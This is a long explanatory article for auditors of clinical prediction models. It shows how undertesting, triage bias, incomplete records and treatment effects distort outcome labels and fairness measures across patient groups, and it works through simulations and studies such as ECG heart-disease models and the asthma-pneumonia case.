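The same problem affects the triage score. If nurses underrate Black patients' illness, a Black patient with a score of 3 is sicker on average than a White patient with a 3. Black patients would then be undertested even if both groups were tested at the same rate at each score.

There is decent evidence that this happens. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) examined 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments in the northeastern United States. Among patients with chest pain, the average triage score was 2.62 for Black patients and 2.55 for White patients, which means nurses rated Black patients as slightly less urgent. Doctors then did more for the Black patients, who averaged 4.32 units on a standard billing measure of physician work that rises with scans and treatments, compared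 with 3.55 for White patients. Among those with a score of exactly 3, the averages were 3.90 for Black patients and 3.04 for White patients.

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, compared scores with the care patients later needed, over 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals in northern California. They judged about a third of the scores wrong. Compared with White patients, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of a score that wasn't urgent enough and a 4.6% higher risk of one that was too urgent. The researchers counted a score of 2 or 3 as too urgent if the patient used fewer than two types of resource, such as lab work or a scan, so the 4.6% may partly reflect doctors ordering too few tests for Black patients.

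Triage bias varies, though. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* found that nurses at one centre were less likely to send Black and Hispanic patients to the high-acuity area, but only for complaints such as chest pain and breathlessness, where the nurse relies heavily on the patient's account. In children's behavioural health emergencies, *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* found that 8.3% of visits by Black patients and 8.5% of visits by White patients got too low a priority.

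An auditor can run the matched comparison with and without the triage score and report both results. Chang and colleagues found similar results without the score, including the reversal for troponin. Biased scores are therefore unlikely to have produced their findings, although matching only on age, sex and complaint leaves severity largely uncontrolled.

### Too few tests or too many

A gap that remains after matching can mean that doctors test one group too little or the other too much. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* (Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues, 2024) covers 3.7 million hospital encounters in four US states, all ending with a vague diagnosis such as chest pain or fainting. Among patients sent home from the emergency department, the odds of having had a related scan, stress test or endoscopy were 26% lower for Black patients than for White patients.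 The gap was much smaller for patients kept for observation and disappeared for inpatients.

If a patient with a vague final diagnosis was tested, the tests usually found nothing. The researchers therefore suspect that White patients got more unnecessary tests, but they also raise the possibility that doctors missed more disease in Black patients. Unnecessary tests would change few labels, because most of the patients tested would be healthy and untested patients are labeled negative by default, but missed disease would leave sick patients wrongly labeled negative. The study can't settle which explanation is right, because most patients whose tests found something got a more specific diagnosis and so were not in the sample.

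Even clinically justified differences in testing can distort the labels. For example, doctors check the kidneys of people with diabetes because diabetes damages the kidneys.

In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that diabetes was the main influence on who got a urine test for kidney disease. It multiplied the odds of a test within six months by about ten. Kidney disease is therefore more likely to go unrecorded in people without diabetes, so a group with less diabetes will have less complete labels even if every doctor follows good practice.

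### Outcomes at other hospitals

An untested patient's missing result is visible in the record, but the record of a patient who goes to another hospital looks the same as that of a patient who stayed well. The Duke University dissertation *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models* (Yan, 2025) defines observability as the probability that an outcome is recorded, given that it happened. Differential observability means that this probability differs between groups.

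A hospital doesn't record readmissions that never happened, so observability equals the recorded rate divided by the true rate. To estimate the true rate, Yan used claims from Medicare, the US public insurer, which cover readmissions to any hospital. Yan gave more weight to patients in the claims who resembled the hospital's own in age, sex, race, length of stay and diagnoses, then used the weighted readmission rate as the estimate. This method doesn't require linking individual patients between the two datasets.

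Yan applied this to 5,564 hospital stays by Duke patients with kidney failure. Duke's records held about 92% of their readmissions within 30 days.

| Group | Readmitted, on record | Readmitted, estimated | Share on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 24.8% | 25.3% | 98% |
| Women | 25.6% | 30.5% | 84% |
| White | 23.6% | 29.5% | 80% |
| Black | 25.8% | 26.8% | 93% |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 26.3% | 57% |

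Men and women had nearly the same recorded readmission rate, but the estimated rate was five percentage points higher for women. Black patients had a higher recorded rate than White patients but a lower estimated rate. Duke's records captured Black patients' readmissions most completely, so an auditor shouldn't assume that minority patients always have the least complete records. Duke treats both local residents and people referred from across North Carolina. If more of its White patients came from far away, more of them may have been readmitted to hospitals nearer home.

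The estimate for Hispanic patients is imprecise because it is based on only 93 stays, and its confidence interval runs from 31% to 84%. For Black patients, dividing the two rates gives 96%, not the 93% that Yan reports, though the ranking is the same. The method also assumes that similar patients are equally likely to return to hospital whether Duke or another hospital treated them.

As with the cost label, checks against the recorded outcomes do not reveal the problem. In a simulation that Yan and co-authors first published in 2022, two groups had the same true risk, but one group's outcomes often went unrecorded. Adding group membership to the model cut the calibration gap on recorded outcomes from 37 percentage points to almost nothing. But the model then gave lower risks to the group with missing outcomes, which introduced a bias when measured against the true outcomes.

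Without claims data, an auditor can count how many patients in each group live near the health system or have a primary care doctor in it. Counting later visits is less reliable, since healthy patients also don't come back.

### Filters for complete data

Developers often handle incomplete records by keeping only patients with plenty of data. In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) applied 19 such filters, one at a time, to four datasets with about 12 million patients in total. Requiring at least one recorded medication left only 33% of patients at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and 35% at Columbia University in New York. Requiring six years of records left 18% at Cedars-Sinai and 44% at Columbia.

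At Cedars-Sinai, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of White patients. At Columbia, 18 filters removed a larger share of American Indian and Alaska Native patients than of any other group. The differences between groups were smaller in All of Us, a national research programme that recruits volunteers and aims for diversity. With millions of patients, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so the number of filters showing a difference is a poor guide to how large the differences are. The researchers did not test how the filters affect a model.

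They advise reporting each group's numbers before and after filtering, so the count table starts with every patient the model scores. An auditor who starts from the developers' filtered data would not see the patients that filtering removed.

### Gaps in the model's inputs

When nobody orders a test, its result can be missing from the model's inputs as well as from its labels. In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) used first-day lab results from 36,296 intensive care patients to predict death in the following week. They chose death partly because it is less prone to misdiagnosis, so that any unfairness would come from the inputs. Black patients had an average of 5.2 test orders on the first day, compared with 5.9 for other patients. Women also had fewer orders than men, and publicly insured patients had fewer than privately insured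 patients. The variety of tests was about the same across groups, so the readings for patients with fewer orders differed mostly in being older.

Most models need a value for every input, so developers fill the gaps with estimates (imputation). The simplest method inserts the median of the recorded values. A more elaborate one predicts each missing value from the patient's other results, and some statisticians recommend including the patient's group in that prediction.

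Including the group hardly changed overall accuracy, with an AUC of 0.738 instead of 0.742. But when the researchers simulated giving priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, including the group halved the priority given to Black patients and doubled the gap in false negative rates to their disadvantage. The same method gave the smallest gap between women and men. In simulations, no method was fairest under every pattern of missing data.

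The test set had only about 3,600 patients, so the exact gaps between groups are uncertain, and they could be quite different at another hospital. An auditor should rerun the group comparison with at least two ways of filling in missing values, including the one the hospital's live system uses.

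## How missing test results make a model err more for one group

Developers usually either label untested patients negative or leave them out of the training data. Both choices can distort the model's scores more for one group than for another.

### Labelling untested patients negative

Chang and colleagues analyse the effect of these negative labels with a causal diagram, which sets out which variables influence which. It has five variables:

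- A is the patient's group.
- X is the set of recorded features that the model uses, such as age and symptoms.
- T is 1 if a doctor tested the patient and 0 if not.
- Y is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not.
- Ỹ is the label on record.

The features affect both whether a patient is ill (Y) and whether a doctor orders the test (T). The patient's group also affects testing, and it may affect the features or the illness. The label is Ỹ = Y × T, so it is positive only for a patient who is both ill and tested. The researchers assume that tests are always right. Their argument also covers a test that misses more disease in one group, because a false negative has the same effect on the label as no test.

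In this notation, disparate censorship means that P(T = 1 | A = 0) and P(T = 1 | A = 1) differ. For undertesting, let r be a patient's probability of illness given their features. Doctors undertest group 1 relative to group 0 if

∫ max(0, P(T = 1 | r, A = 0) − P(T = 1 | r, A = 1)) dr > 0,

which means that over some range of risk they test group 1 less often. The formula ignores any range where they test group 1 more often. Doctors can therefore undertest each group relative to the other, for example men at low risk and women at high risk.

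Equal testing rates don't rule out undertesting. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, with 200 at high risk in group A and 400 in group B. If doctors test 200 high-risk patients in each group and nobody else, both groups have a testing rate of 20%, but half of group B's high-risk patients go untested.

Among patients with features x in group a, the share with a positive label is the true risk multiplied by the share tested:

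P(Ỹ = 1 | x, a) = P(Y = 1 | x, a) × P(T = 1 | x, a).

This holds because, in the diagram, doctors know nothing about the illness beyond x and a. If they test half of the patients with a 20% risk, the model learns that the risk is 10%.

### When undertesting leads to unequal performance

Undertesting makes a model perform worse for one group than for another only under some conditions, which Chang and colleagues work out for three settings. They measure performance by the AUC within each group and by a cross-group AUC, which is the chance that a random ill patient from one group gets a higher score than a random healthy patient from the other. They don't report false negative rates.

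In the simplest setting, both groups have the same mix of features, and patients with the same features have the same risk whichever group they belong to. If the model has no information about a patient's group, it can't perform differently for the two groups, even if doctors test one of them half as often. The missing labels lower the scores of both groups equally. The researchers consider this setting unlikely in practice, because records contain proxies for group membership even after developers remove the group variable.

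In another setting, the same features still carry the same risk in both groups, but features that signal illness are more common in one group. In an invented example, each group has 1,000 patients, and the risk is 10% for patients with mild findings and 20% for those with strong findings.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild findings | 800 patients, 80 ill | 200 patients, 20 ill |
| Strong findings | 200 patients, 40 ill | 800 patients, 160 ill |

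Suppose doctors test everyone in group A but only a random quarter of group B, the sicker group. Of the 1,000 patients with mild findings, 85 get a positive label (80 from A and 5 from B). Of the 1,000 with strong findings, 80 do (40 from each group). A model trained on these labels will predict slightly higher risk for mild findings than for strong ones.

If the hospital flags the higher-scoring half of patients, it now flags those with mild findings and misses 33% of the ill patients in group A and 89% of those in group B. With complete testing, it would have flagged the patients with strong findings and missed 67% of the ill patients in A and 11% in B.

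If doctors instead test everyone in group B and a quarter of group A, 4% of patients with mild findings and 17% of those with strong findings get positive labels. A model trained on these labels underestimates the risks but still ranks patients with strong findings above those with mild findings.

In general, the labels preserve the order of patients' risks if ill patients at higher risk are no more likely to go untested than ill patients at lower risk. Undertesting the sicker group can break this condition, because higher-risk patients are more likely to come from that group.

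Chang and colleagues prove that the performance gap shrinks to zero with enough data if doctors undertest the lower-risk group, or if every ill patient is tested. They assume that the features perfectly separate ill patients from healthy ones, and that doctors test everyone above a cutoff and a small random share of the rest.

They also simulated this setting. Each patient had ten features that added up to a severity score, and patients who scored above 5 were ill. Doctors tested everyone who scored above their group's cutoff and 5% of those below it. With a cutoff of 5, they missed no ill patients, but with a cutoff of 7, they missed most of those who scored between 5 and 7. The researchers trained each model on 2,000 patients, tested it on 20,000 and repeated this 100 times.

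| Group that doctors undertest (cutoff of 7) | AUC, low-risk group | AUC, high-risk group | Gap in AUC | Gap in cross-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.007 | 0.039 |
| High-risk group | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.166 |
| Low-risk group | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.010 | 0.057 |

Undertesting the high-risk group damaged the model much more than undertesting the low-risk group. But the high-risk group still had the higher AUC even when it was the one undertested. Both groups shared one model, so wrong labels in one group also made the scores worse in the other. An auditor who compared only the AUC within each group might conclude that the model served the undertested group better.

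The sizes of these gaps probably don't carry over to hospitals, because few real models screen a population in which most people are ill. In the simulation, about nine in ten patients in the high-risk group are ill, compared with fewer than three in ten in the low-risk group. The strict cutoff therefore mislabels 68% of the high-risk group but only 26% of the low-risk group, which explains much of the contrast.

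### When the same symptoms mean different risks

In the remaining setting, the groups have the same mix of features, but the same features indicate a different risk in each group. Chang and colleagues give the example of heart attacks, which can cause different symptoms in women and men.

Missing test results don't necessarily make a model err more for one group if doctors weigh each symptom in proportion to how strongly it predicts the disease in that patient's group. If doctors then require a higher level of risk before testing one group, that group will have fewer positive labels, but its highest-risk patients will still be the most likely to be tested. But if doctors look for men's typical symptoms in women, they can miss women at very high risk while testing others at lower risk.

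To simulate this, the researchers rotated the rule that determined who was ill in one group, so that it no longer matched the rule doctors used for testing. At 0° the doctors' rule fits the group, and the fit worsens as the angle increases. The other group, which was fully tested, had an AUC of 0.977 throughout.

| Mismatch between symptoms and testing rule | AUC, cutoff of 5 | AUC, cutoff of 7 |
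|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.976 | 0.834 |
| 90° | 0.914 | 0.763 |
| 180° | 0.844 | 0.710 |

With a cutoff of 5, doctors applied the same rule to both groups, but a mismatch of 90° still produced a gap of 0.06. Using the same testing criteria for everyone can therefore be unfair if they fit one group better.

At 0° with a cutoff of 7, the two groups are identical and there should be no gap according to the proof for this setting, but the simulation shows a gap of 0.14. One reason is that the proof applies as the amount of data grows without limit, but the simulation had only 2,000 training patients, few of whom would have been ill, below the cutoff and tested anyway.

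The effect of undertesting also depends on whether the model uses group membership as an input. The proof for this setting assumes that it does, so the model can learn the pattern of missing labels in one group without changing the other group's scores. In a separate simulation with identical groups and a model that did not use group membership, undertesting did not widen the gap between the groups.

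An auditor can use these settings as a checklist. Comparing the distribution of each feature between groups is easy. Threshold tests can help show whether doctors apply a higher threshold to the sicker group. Checking whether the same symptoms mean different risks in different groups is harder, because the available outcomes are incomplete. Chang and colleagues suggest relying on medical knowledge for this check.

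### Low scores that lead to fewer tests

A model trained on these labels can worsen the undertesting. If it gives a group low scores, doctors may test that group less, and the untested patients then enter the next round of training data as negatives. Chang and colleagues described this feedback loop but did not simulate it.

How fast the loop grows depends on how the hospital uses the scores. Suppose groups A and B both have a true risk of 20%, the model can tell the groups apart, and doctors test 90% of group A and 60% of group B. The model learns a risk of 18% for group A and 12% for group B.

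If the hospital then tests everyone with a score above 15% and 5% of the rest, it will find the disease in 20% of group A and 1% of group B, and the retrained model will give group B a risk of 1%. If the hospital instead keeps testing 90% of group A and 60% of group B, in proportion to their scores, the next model will again estimate risks of 18% and 12%, so the error will persist but not grow.

In both cases, the retrained model's predictions match the record, so an auditor who compared a predicted risk of 1% with a recorded rate of 1% would find perfect calibration. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses a related problem, in which deploying a model causes harm while its measured performance stays the same.

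Doctors find disease mostly in the patients they test, much as police discover crime where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) uses a mathematical model to show how software that directs patrols using arrest data can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rate.

The same loop can occur without software. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* uses simulated cases to show how diagnostic errors can mislead research about a disease, which then shapes how doctors diagnose it. Patient Safety Learning's summary of the article (2024) gives the example of women with "atypical" heart attack symptoms. Doctors evaluate these women less often than men with "classic" symptoms, so the women's heart attacks are underrepresented in the evidence that later doctors learn from.

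Other research examines feedback loops in which a model's predictions affect treatment, and the resulting outcomes are used to retrain the model. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves a machine that oxygenates the blood for patients with at least a 10% predicted chance, so this patient and others like them don't get it and die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

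Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that when clinicians follow a model's predictions, later data shift towards those predictions, even wrong ones. In a simulation with intensive care records, they examined how much clinicians' trust in the model affected the resulting rise in false positives.

The best evidence from a working system suggests that each round of retraining makes a model modestly worse. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied a model that warns of deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented the outcome, then simulated retraining across a range of plausible rates. Retraining changed the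 AUC by less than 2% each time, but the changes accumulated over successive rounds.

Chang and colleagues describe a different loop, in which a high-risk patient gets a negative label because an alert led to successful treatment. In the testing loop, the misleading labels come mostly from patients with low scores. A hospital wouldn't find those patients by reviewing charts after alerts, so it would have to test some patients with low scores.

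### Training only on tested patients

Leaving untested patients out of the training data avoids labeling those who are ill as negative. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, note that a model trained only on tested patients could in principle learn the true risk for each set of features. This requires tested and untested patients with the same features to have the same risk.

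Doctors often have information that the model lacks. A model that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity, has no data on whether the patient is sweating or has crushing chest pain. If the ECG looks normal, a doctor will usually order an invasive test only because of some other worrying sign. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore an unusually ill group, and a model trained on them can learn that a normal ECG predicts disease.

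Schubert and colleagues derive this effect with Bayes' rule. They divide disease into a part that the model's input can reveal and a part that it can't. The invisible part affects a share π of patients, whatever their input x. Let a(x) be the chance that a patient with input x gets the test if they have invisible disease, and b(x) the chance if they don't. Among tested patients with input x, the odds of invisible disease are

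π/(1 − π) × a(x)/b(x),

and among untested patients they are

π/(1 − π) × (1 − a(x))/(1 − b(x)).

If invisible disease tends to cause other signs that prompt a test, a(x) is larger than b(x). Among patients with the same input, invisible disease is then more common in those who were tested, and less common in those who were not, than in the group as a whole.

The ratio a(x)/b(x) is largest for reassuring inputs, because doctors rarely test these patients for any other reason. For alarming inputs, doctors test nearly everyone, so the ratio is close to 1. The input is therefore associated with invisible disease among tested patients, even though the two are unrelated in the whole population.

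### A worked example

This example uses the simulation settings of Schubert and colleagues and assumes that 10% of patients have invisible disease. Among patients without invisible disease, the chance of visible disease is 0.05 + 0.30x, so it rises from 5% to 35% as the input x goes from 0 to 1.

A sign that is unavailable to the model appears in 90% of patients with invisible disease and 10% of other patients. Doctors test 90% of patients with this sign. Without the sign, they test a share of 0.05 + 0.85x, which rises from 5% to 90% as x goes from 0 to 1.

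Of every 1,000 patients with the lowest input (x = 0), 100 have invisible disease. Doctors test 81.5% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05), or about 82 people. They test 13.5% of the other 900 (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 122 people, of whom about 6 have visible disease. So about 88 of the 203 tested patients (43%) are ill, compared with about 57 of the 797 untested patients (7%).

| | Lowest input | Middle input | Highest input |
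|---|---|---|---|
| Share tested | 20% | 55% | 90% |
| Invisible disease among the tested | 40% | 16% | 10% |
| Any disease among the tested, which the model learns | 43% | 32% | 41.5% |
| Any disease among the untested | 7% | 23% | 41.5% |
| Any disease among all patients | 14.5% | 28% | 41.5% |

A model trained on tested patients gives its highest risk score to patients with the lowest input, which is the most reassuring value. Its predictions are correct for tested patients, so neither more data nor a better algorithm would help. But for untested patients with the lowest input, it predicts about six times the true risk.

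The order reverses because, between the lowest and the highest input, visible disease among tested patients rises by 28.5 percentage points, but invisible disease falls by 30.

In this example, labelling the untested patients as negative would have produced a better ranking than leaving them out. The model would have learned risks of 9%, 18% and 37% for the three inputs, which are too low but in the right order. Leaving untested patients out is therefore not always safer.

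Schubert and colleagues varied how much doctors relied on this testing policy and what share of cases were invisible disease. When doctors relied on the policy fully, the AUC among untested patients fell below 0.5 once invisible disease made up about 35% to 40% of all cases. The share in the worked example is 36%. When the share was 70%, the AUC fell to 0.38. That assumption is extreme, since it implies that about a third of all patients have disease that the input can't reveal.

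With the same 70% share, they also varied how selective the testing was, from random testing to the full policy. A little selectivity slightly improved the ranking of untested patients because it removed some unpredictable cases from that group. The AUC fell below 0.5 only once testing was about 60% of the way to the full policy. Neither selective testing nor invisible disease alone reversed the ranking.

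They then tried to repair the model by weighting, which counts some tested patients more heavily so that they better represent the untested.

| Training method | AUC among untested patients |
|---|---|
| No weights | 0.378 |
| Weights based on the model's input | 0.378 |
| Weights based on the input and the hidden sign | 0.638 |
| No weights, visible disease as the label | 0.638 |

Weights based on the input alone changed nothing, because ill and healthy patients with the same input get the same weight, which leaves the proportion who are ill at that input unchanged. Including the hidden sign solved the problem, but the researchers could do this only because they had created the sign themselves. In a real hospital, the auditor would need a record of what the doctor saw.

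A model that predicted only visible disease ranked patients equally well, but its risk estimates were less accurate because they left out invisible cases. Building such a model also requires a label that distinguishes visible from invisible disease.

### Electrocardiograms and heart disease

Real ECG models show the pattern this argument predicts. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on catheterised emergency patients at a US hospital. The models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among such patients, but below 0.5 among untested ones, at 0.381 to 0.478 for later cardiac events and 0.387 to 0.442 for deaths within 30 days.

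Cardiac events are only a proxy for missed blockages, so the low AUCs are not direct evidence that the models wrongly predicted who had a blocked artery.

To test whether undiagnosed disease was the cause, the researchers trained more models on 13,589 patients from a hospital in Chongqing, China, who had all undergone catheterisation. Each model predicted a different diagnosis. The researchers then applied the models to the untested US patients.

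| Diagnosis used as the label | AUC for that diagnosis, Chongqing | AUC for cardiac events, untested US patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack from a sudden blockage of an artery | 0.866 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.908 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.737 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.517 |

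Unstable angina is a sudden shortage of blood to the heart without detectable damage to the muscle, and the ECG can be normal. The model trained to predict it ranked the untested patients backwards. Cardiac events occurred in 34.3% of the tenth with the lowest scores and 5.7% of the tenth with the highest. For the model trained to predict sudden blockages, the rate rose from 2.7% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 30.5% in the highest.

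A model trained to predict acute coronary syndrome, which covers STEMI, NSTEMI and unstable angina, was hardly better than guessing. Patients with the model's lowest scores and those with its highest both had high rates of cardiac events. The diagnosis was a sensible one to predict because doctors want to find all three conditions, but about 70% of the cases in the label were unstable angina, which was the misleading part.

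These results fit the theory, but the angina result has another possible explanation. The Chongqing patients without unstable angina included people with heart attacks, who made up about 15% of the sample. A model could partly separate patients with unstable angina from those without it by giving low scores to ECGs that showed a heart attack. It would then rank patients backwards for cardiac events even without selective testing.

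In support of this reading, the angina model also tended to give lower scores to *catheterised* US patients who had cardiac events than to those who did not (AUC 0.402). Schubert and colleagues caution that events in the two groups can reflect different things, since catheterised patients may receive treatment. The comparison between diagnoses is still weaker evidence about selective testing than the simulation is.

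The problem could affect other kinds of models. Some breast cancers leave specks of calcium that are visible on a mammogram, while others don't show up on it and are found through other scans or symptoms. Schubert and colleagues warn that a mammogram model trained on biopsy results would learn from a mixture of both kinds. They recommend either predicting the kind of disease that the input can show or giving the model more of the information that doctors use. They also advise evaluating models on patients whom doctors did not choose to test.

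### How this could affect groups differently

Schubert and colleagues showed how selective testing can reverse a ranking. They did not compare demographic groups, so their work does not show that selective testing harms one group more than another, but the worked example shows how it could.

Suppose doctors act on the hidden sign in group A but ignore it in group B, perhaps because they take group A's accounts of chest pain more seriously. The groups are equally ill, and the model's input doesn't include the patient's group. The table covers 1,000 patients from each group, all with the lowest input.

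| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 203 | 50 |
| Ill, among the tested | 43% | 14.5% |
| Risk predicted by the model | 37% | 37% |
| Ill, among the untested | 7% | 14.5% |

The model gives everyone the same score, but untested patients in group B are twice as likely to be ill as those in group A, because doctors have already found most of the hidden disease in A and almost none of it in B.

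An auditor who checked calibration only among tested patients would find the opposite problem, because in those patients the model appears to understate risk for group A and greatly overstate it for group B. Correcting the scores to fit those patients' results would raise them for group A and lower them for group B, even though group B has more undetected disease.

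## Outcomes that treatment changes or reveals

A missing test leaves an existing illness out of the record, but treatment can change the patient's outcome, so even a complete record may not show how ill the patient would have become without treatment. If doctors treat one group less than another at the same risk, the effect on the record depends on how treatment enters the data.

| Role of treatment | Example | Effect on a group that doctors treat less |
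|---|---|---|
| It prevents the outcome | Statins and heart attacks | Looks riskier than it is by comparison |
| It is the label | Transfer to intensive care | Looks healthier |
| It leaves signs in the model's inputs | Antibiotic orders in a sepsis model | Gets high scores later, or not at all |
| It creates the outcome | Survival after a transplant | Depends on which patients doctors select |

One treatment can play several of these roles. Antibiotics can prevent sepsis, form part of its definition and serve as an input to the model.

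### When treatment prevents the outcome

Suppose that 20% of patients in each of two groups would have a heart attack without treatment, and that a drug halves the risk. Doctors give it to 80% of group A and 40% of group B, choosing at random within each group. The recorded risks are then:

- Group A: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%
- Group B: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%

The less treated group looks riskier, although both groups started with the same risk. Undertesting makes a group look less risky, because it leaves illness off the record. The two effects can cancel out. If the hospital never learns of a quarter of group B's heart attacks, B's recorded rate falls to 12%, the same as A's, even though B has a third more heart attacks than A.

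Treatment also distorts error rates. For example, a model applied to groups of 1,000 patients might flag exactly those who would have a heart attack without the drug.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged, heart attack on record | 120 | 160 |
| Flagged, heart attack prevented by the drug | 80 | 40 |
| Not flagged, no heart attack | 800 | 800 |
| False positive rate on record | 9.1% | 4.8% |

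The model is right about every patient, but its recorded false positive rate is nearly twice as high in group A. An auditor who mistook the 80 prevented heart attacks for false alarms might ask the developers to lower group A's scores.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case of this problem comes from a US project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the project's models, a set of readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment cut their death rate below the average. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent those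 patients home without that treatment.

The project's neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 on one dataset. They had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could check what else they had learned. The team chose logistic regression, in which a person could see and change the weight on asthma.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 of the project's patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but didn't establish this.

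Inspecting a model is less likely to reveal the effect of treatment when that effect appears as a difference between demographic groups. Doctors would question a model in which asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia, but they would have little reason to question a slightly lower risk for women or privately insured patients, even if better treatment entirely explained it.

### Risk without treatment

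Counterfactual risk is the chance of the outcome under a specified treatment decision, which here means no treatment. Let Y⁰ be the outcome a patient would have without treatment and Y¹ the outcome with it, and let T be 1 for treated patients and 0 for others. The recorded outcome is

Y = T × Y¹ + (1 − T) × Y⁰.

A model trained on the record estimates E(Y | x), the average outcome among patients with features x under past care. A doctor deciding whom to treat usually needs E(Y⁰ | x), which is 20% for both groups in the heart attack example. If a treatment helps some patients much more than others, the doctor also needs an estimate of Y¹.

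Some fairness research uses "counterfactual" differently, to ask what would have happened if a person had belonged to another race or sex. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argues against using this kind of counterfactual to assess risk. A child welfare worker needs to know how much danger a child is in, not how much danger the child would be in if they had always belonged to another race.

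*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes three simple ways for developers to handle past treatment and shows how each can mislead. The most common is to ignore it. QRISK3, which British GPs use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers ignored statins that people started during those ten years. A patient may therefore get a low score because similar patients later took the drug.

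Another way is to make treatment an input, as the New Zealand model PREDICT does with blood pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, it predicts a five-year cardiovascular risk of 15%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 11%. Doctors prescribe the medication to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include, so the entry partly stands in for that history. The lower prediction therefore doesn't mean that she should stop taking the medication.

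Developers can also train only on untreated patients. In the heart attack example this would give the right answer, because doctors chose at random which patients to treat. When treatment isn't random, this approach has the same weakness as training only on tested patients, because it works only if the record contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

### Equal error rates on the wrong outcome

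Many methods for making a model fairer adjust its scores until the recorded error rates match across groups. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) proved in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* that the error rates for untreated outcomes will then also match only if a particular balance holds between the groups' risks, treatment rates and responses to treatment.

One way to get that balance is for the groups to have the same recorded risk, the same untreated risk, and the same overall pattern of predictions, treatment and outcomes under treatment. Doctors must also treat the groups equally often among patients with the same prediction and the same untreated outcome. Otherwise the differences have to cancel exactly, and there is no reason to expect that. Giving equally ill patients equal treatment isn't enough if the treatment works better in one group.

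The researchers also simulated 100,000 people in two groups with the same untreated risk. Treatment, which cut the risk by 90%, went to 71% of one group and 40% of the other. They then applied a standard method for equalising recorded error rates. Each false negative rate below is the average of one minus the score among people with the outcome, with no threshold applied.

| False negative rate | More treated group | Less treated group |
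|---|---|---|
| On record, before adjustment | 58% | 56% |
| For untreated outcomes, before | 50% | 50% |
| On record, after adjustment | 63% | 63% |
| For untreated outcomes, after | 58% | 64% |

The adjustment closed a two-point gap in the recorded data but opened a six-point gap in the errors that matter for deciding whom to treat. It raised those errors in both groups and left the less treated group with a higher rate, adding to the disadvantage that group already had.

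Coston and colleagues found a similar problem in real data from over 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The treatment was an investigation, and the outcome was another call about the child within six months. They trained a model to predict the risk of another call without an investigation. The model was poorly calibrated by race when judged against recorded outcomes, because Black families were more likely to be under investigation and investigations reduced later calls. But it was well calibrated for both Black and white families when compared with estimates of what would have happened without an investigation.

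Those estimates assume that the data include everything that influenced both the call workers' decisions and the outcome, which nobody can verify. The researchers therefore checked the model against later decisions by social workers. If the county investigated the half of calls that their model ranked riskiest, it would investigate 73% of the cases in which social workers later removed the child from home. Using a model trained on recorded outcomes, it would investigate only about half of those cases. The researchers did not try the fairness adjustment on these data because recorded error rates were already similar by race, so their evidence that the adjustment can do harm comes from the simulation.

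### Few measurements by patient group

Very few studies from 2025 or 2026 measure how much treatment distorts a clinical model's apparent performance in different groups. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) comes closest. Its method estimates each patient's outcome under a reference treatment and compares it with the prediction. It then repeatedly splits the patients into subgroups where the two disagree most, so an auditor doesn't have to choose the groups in advance.

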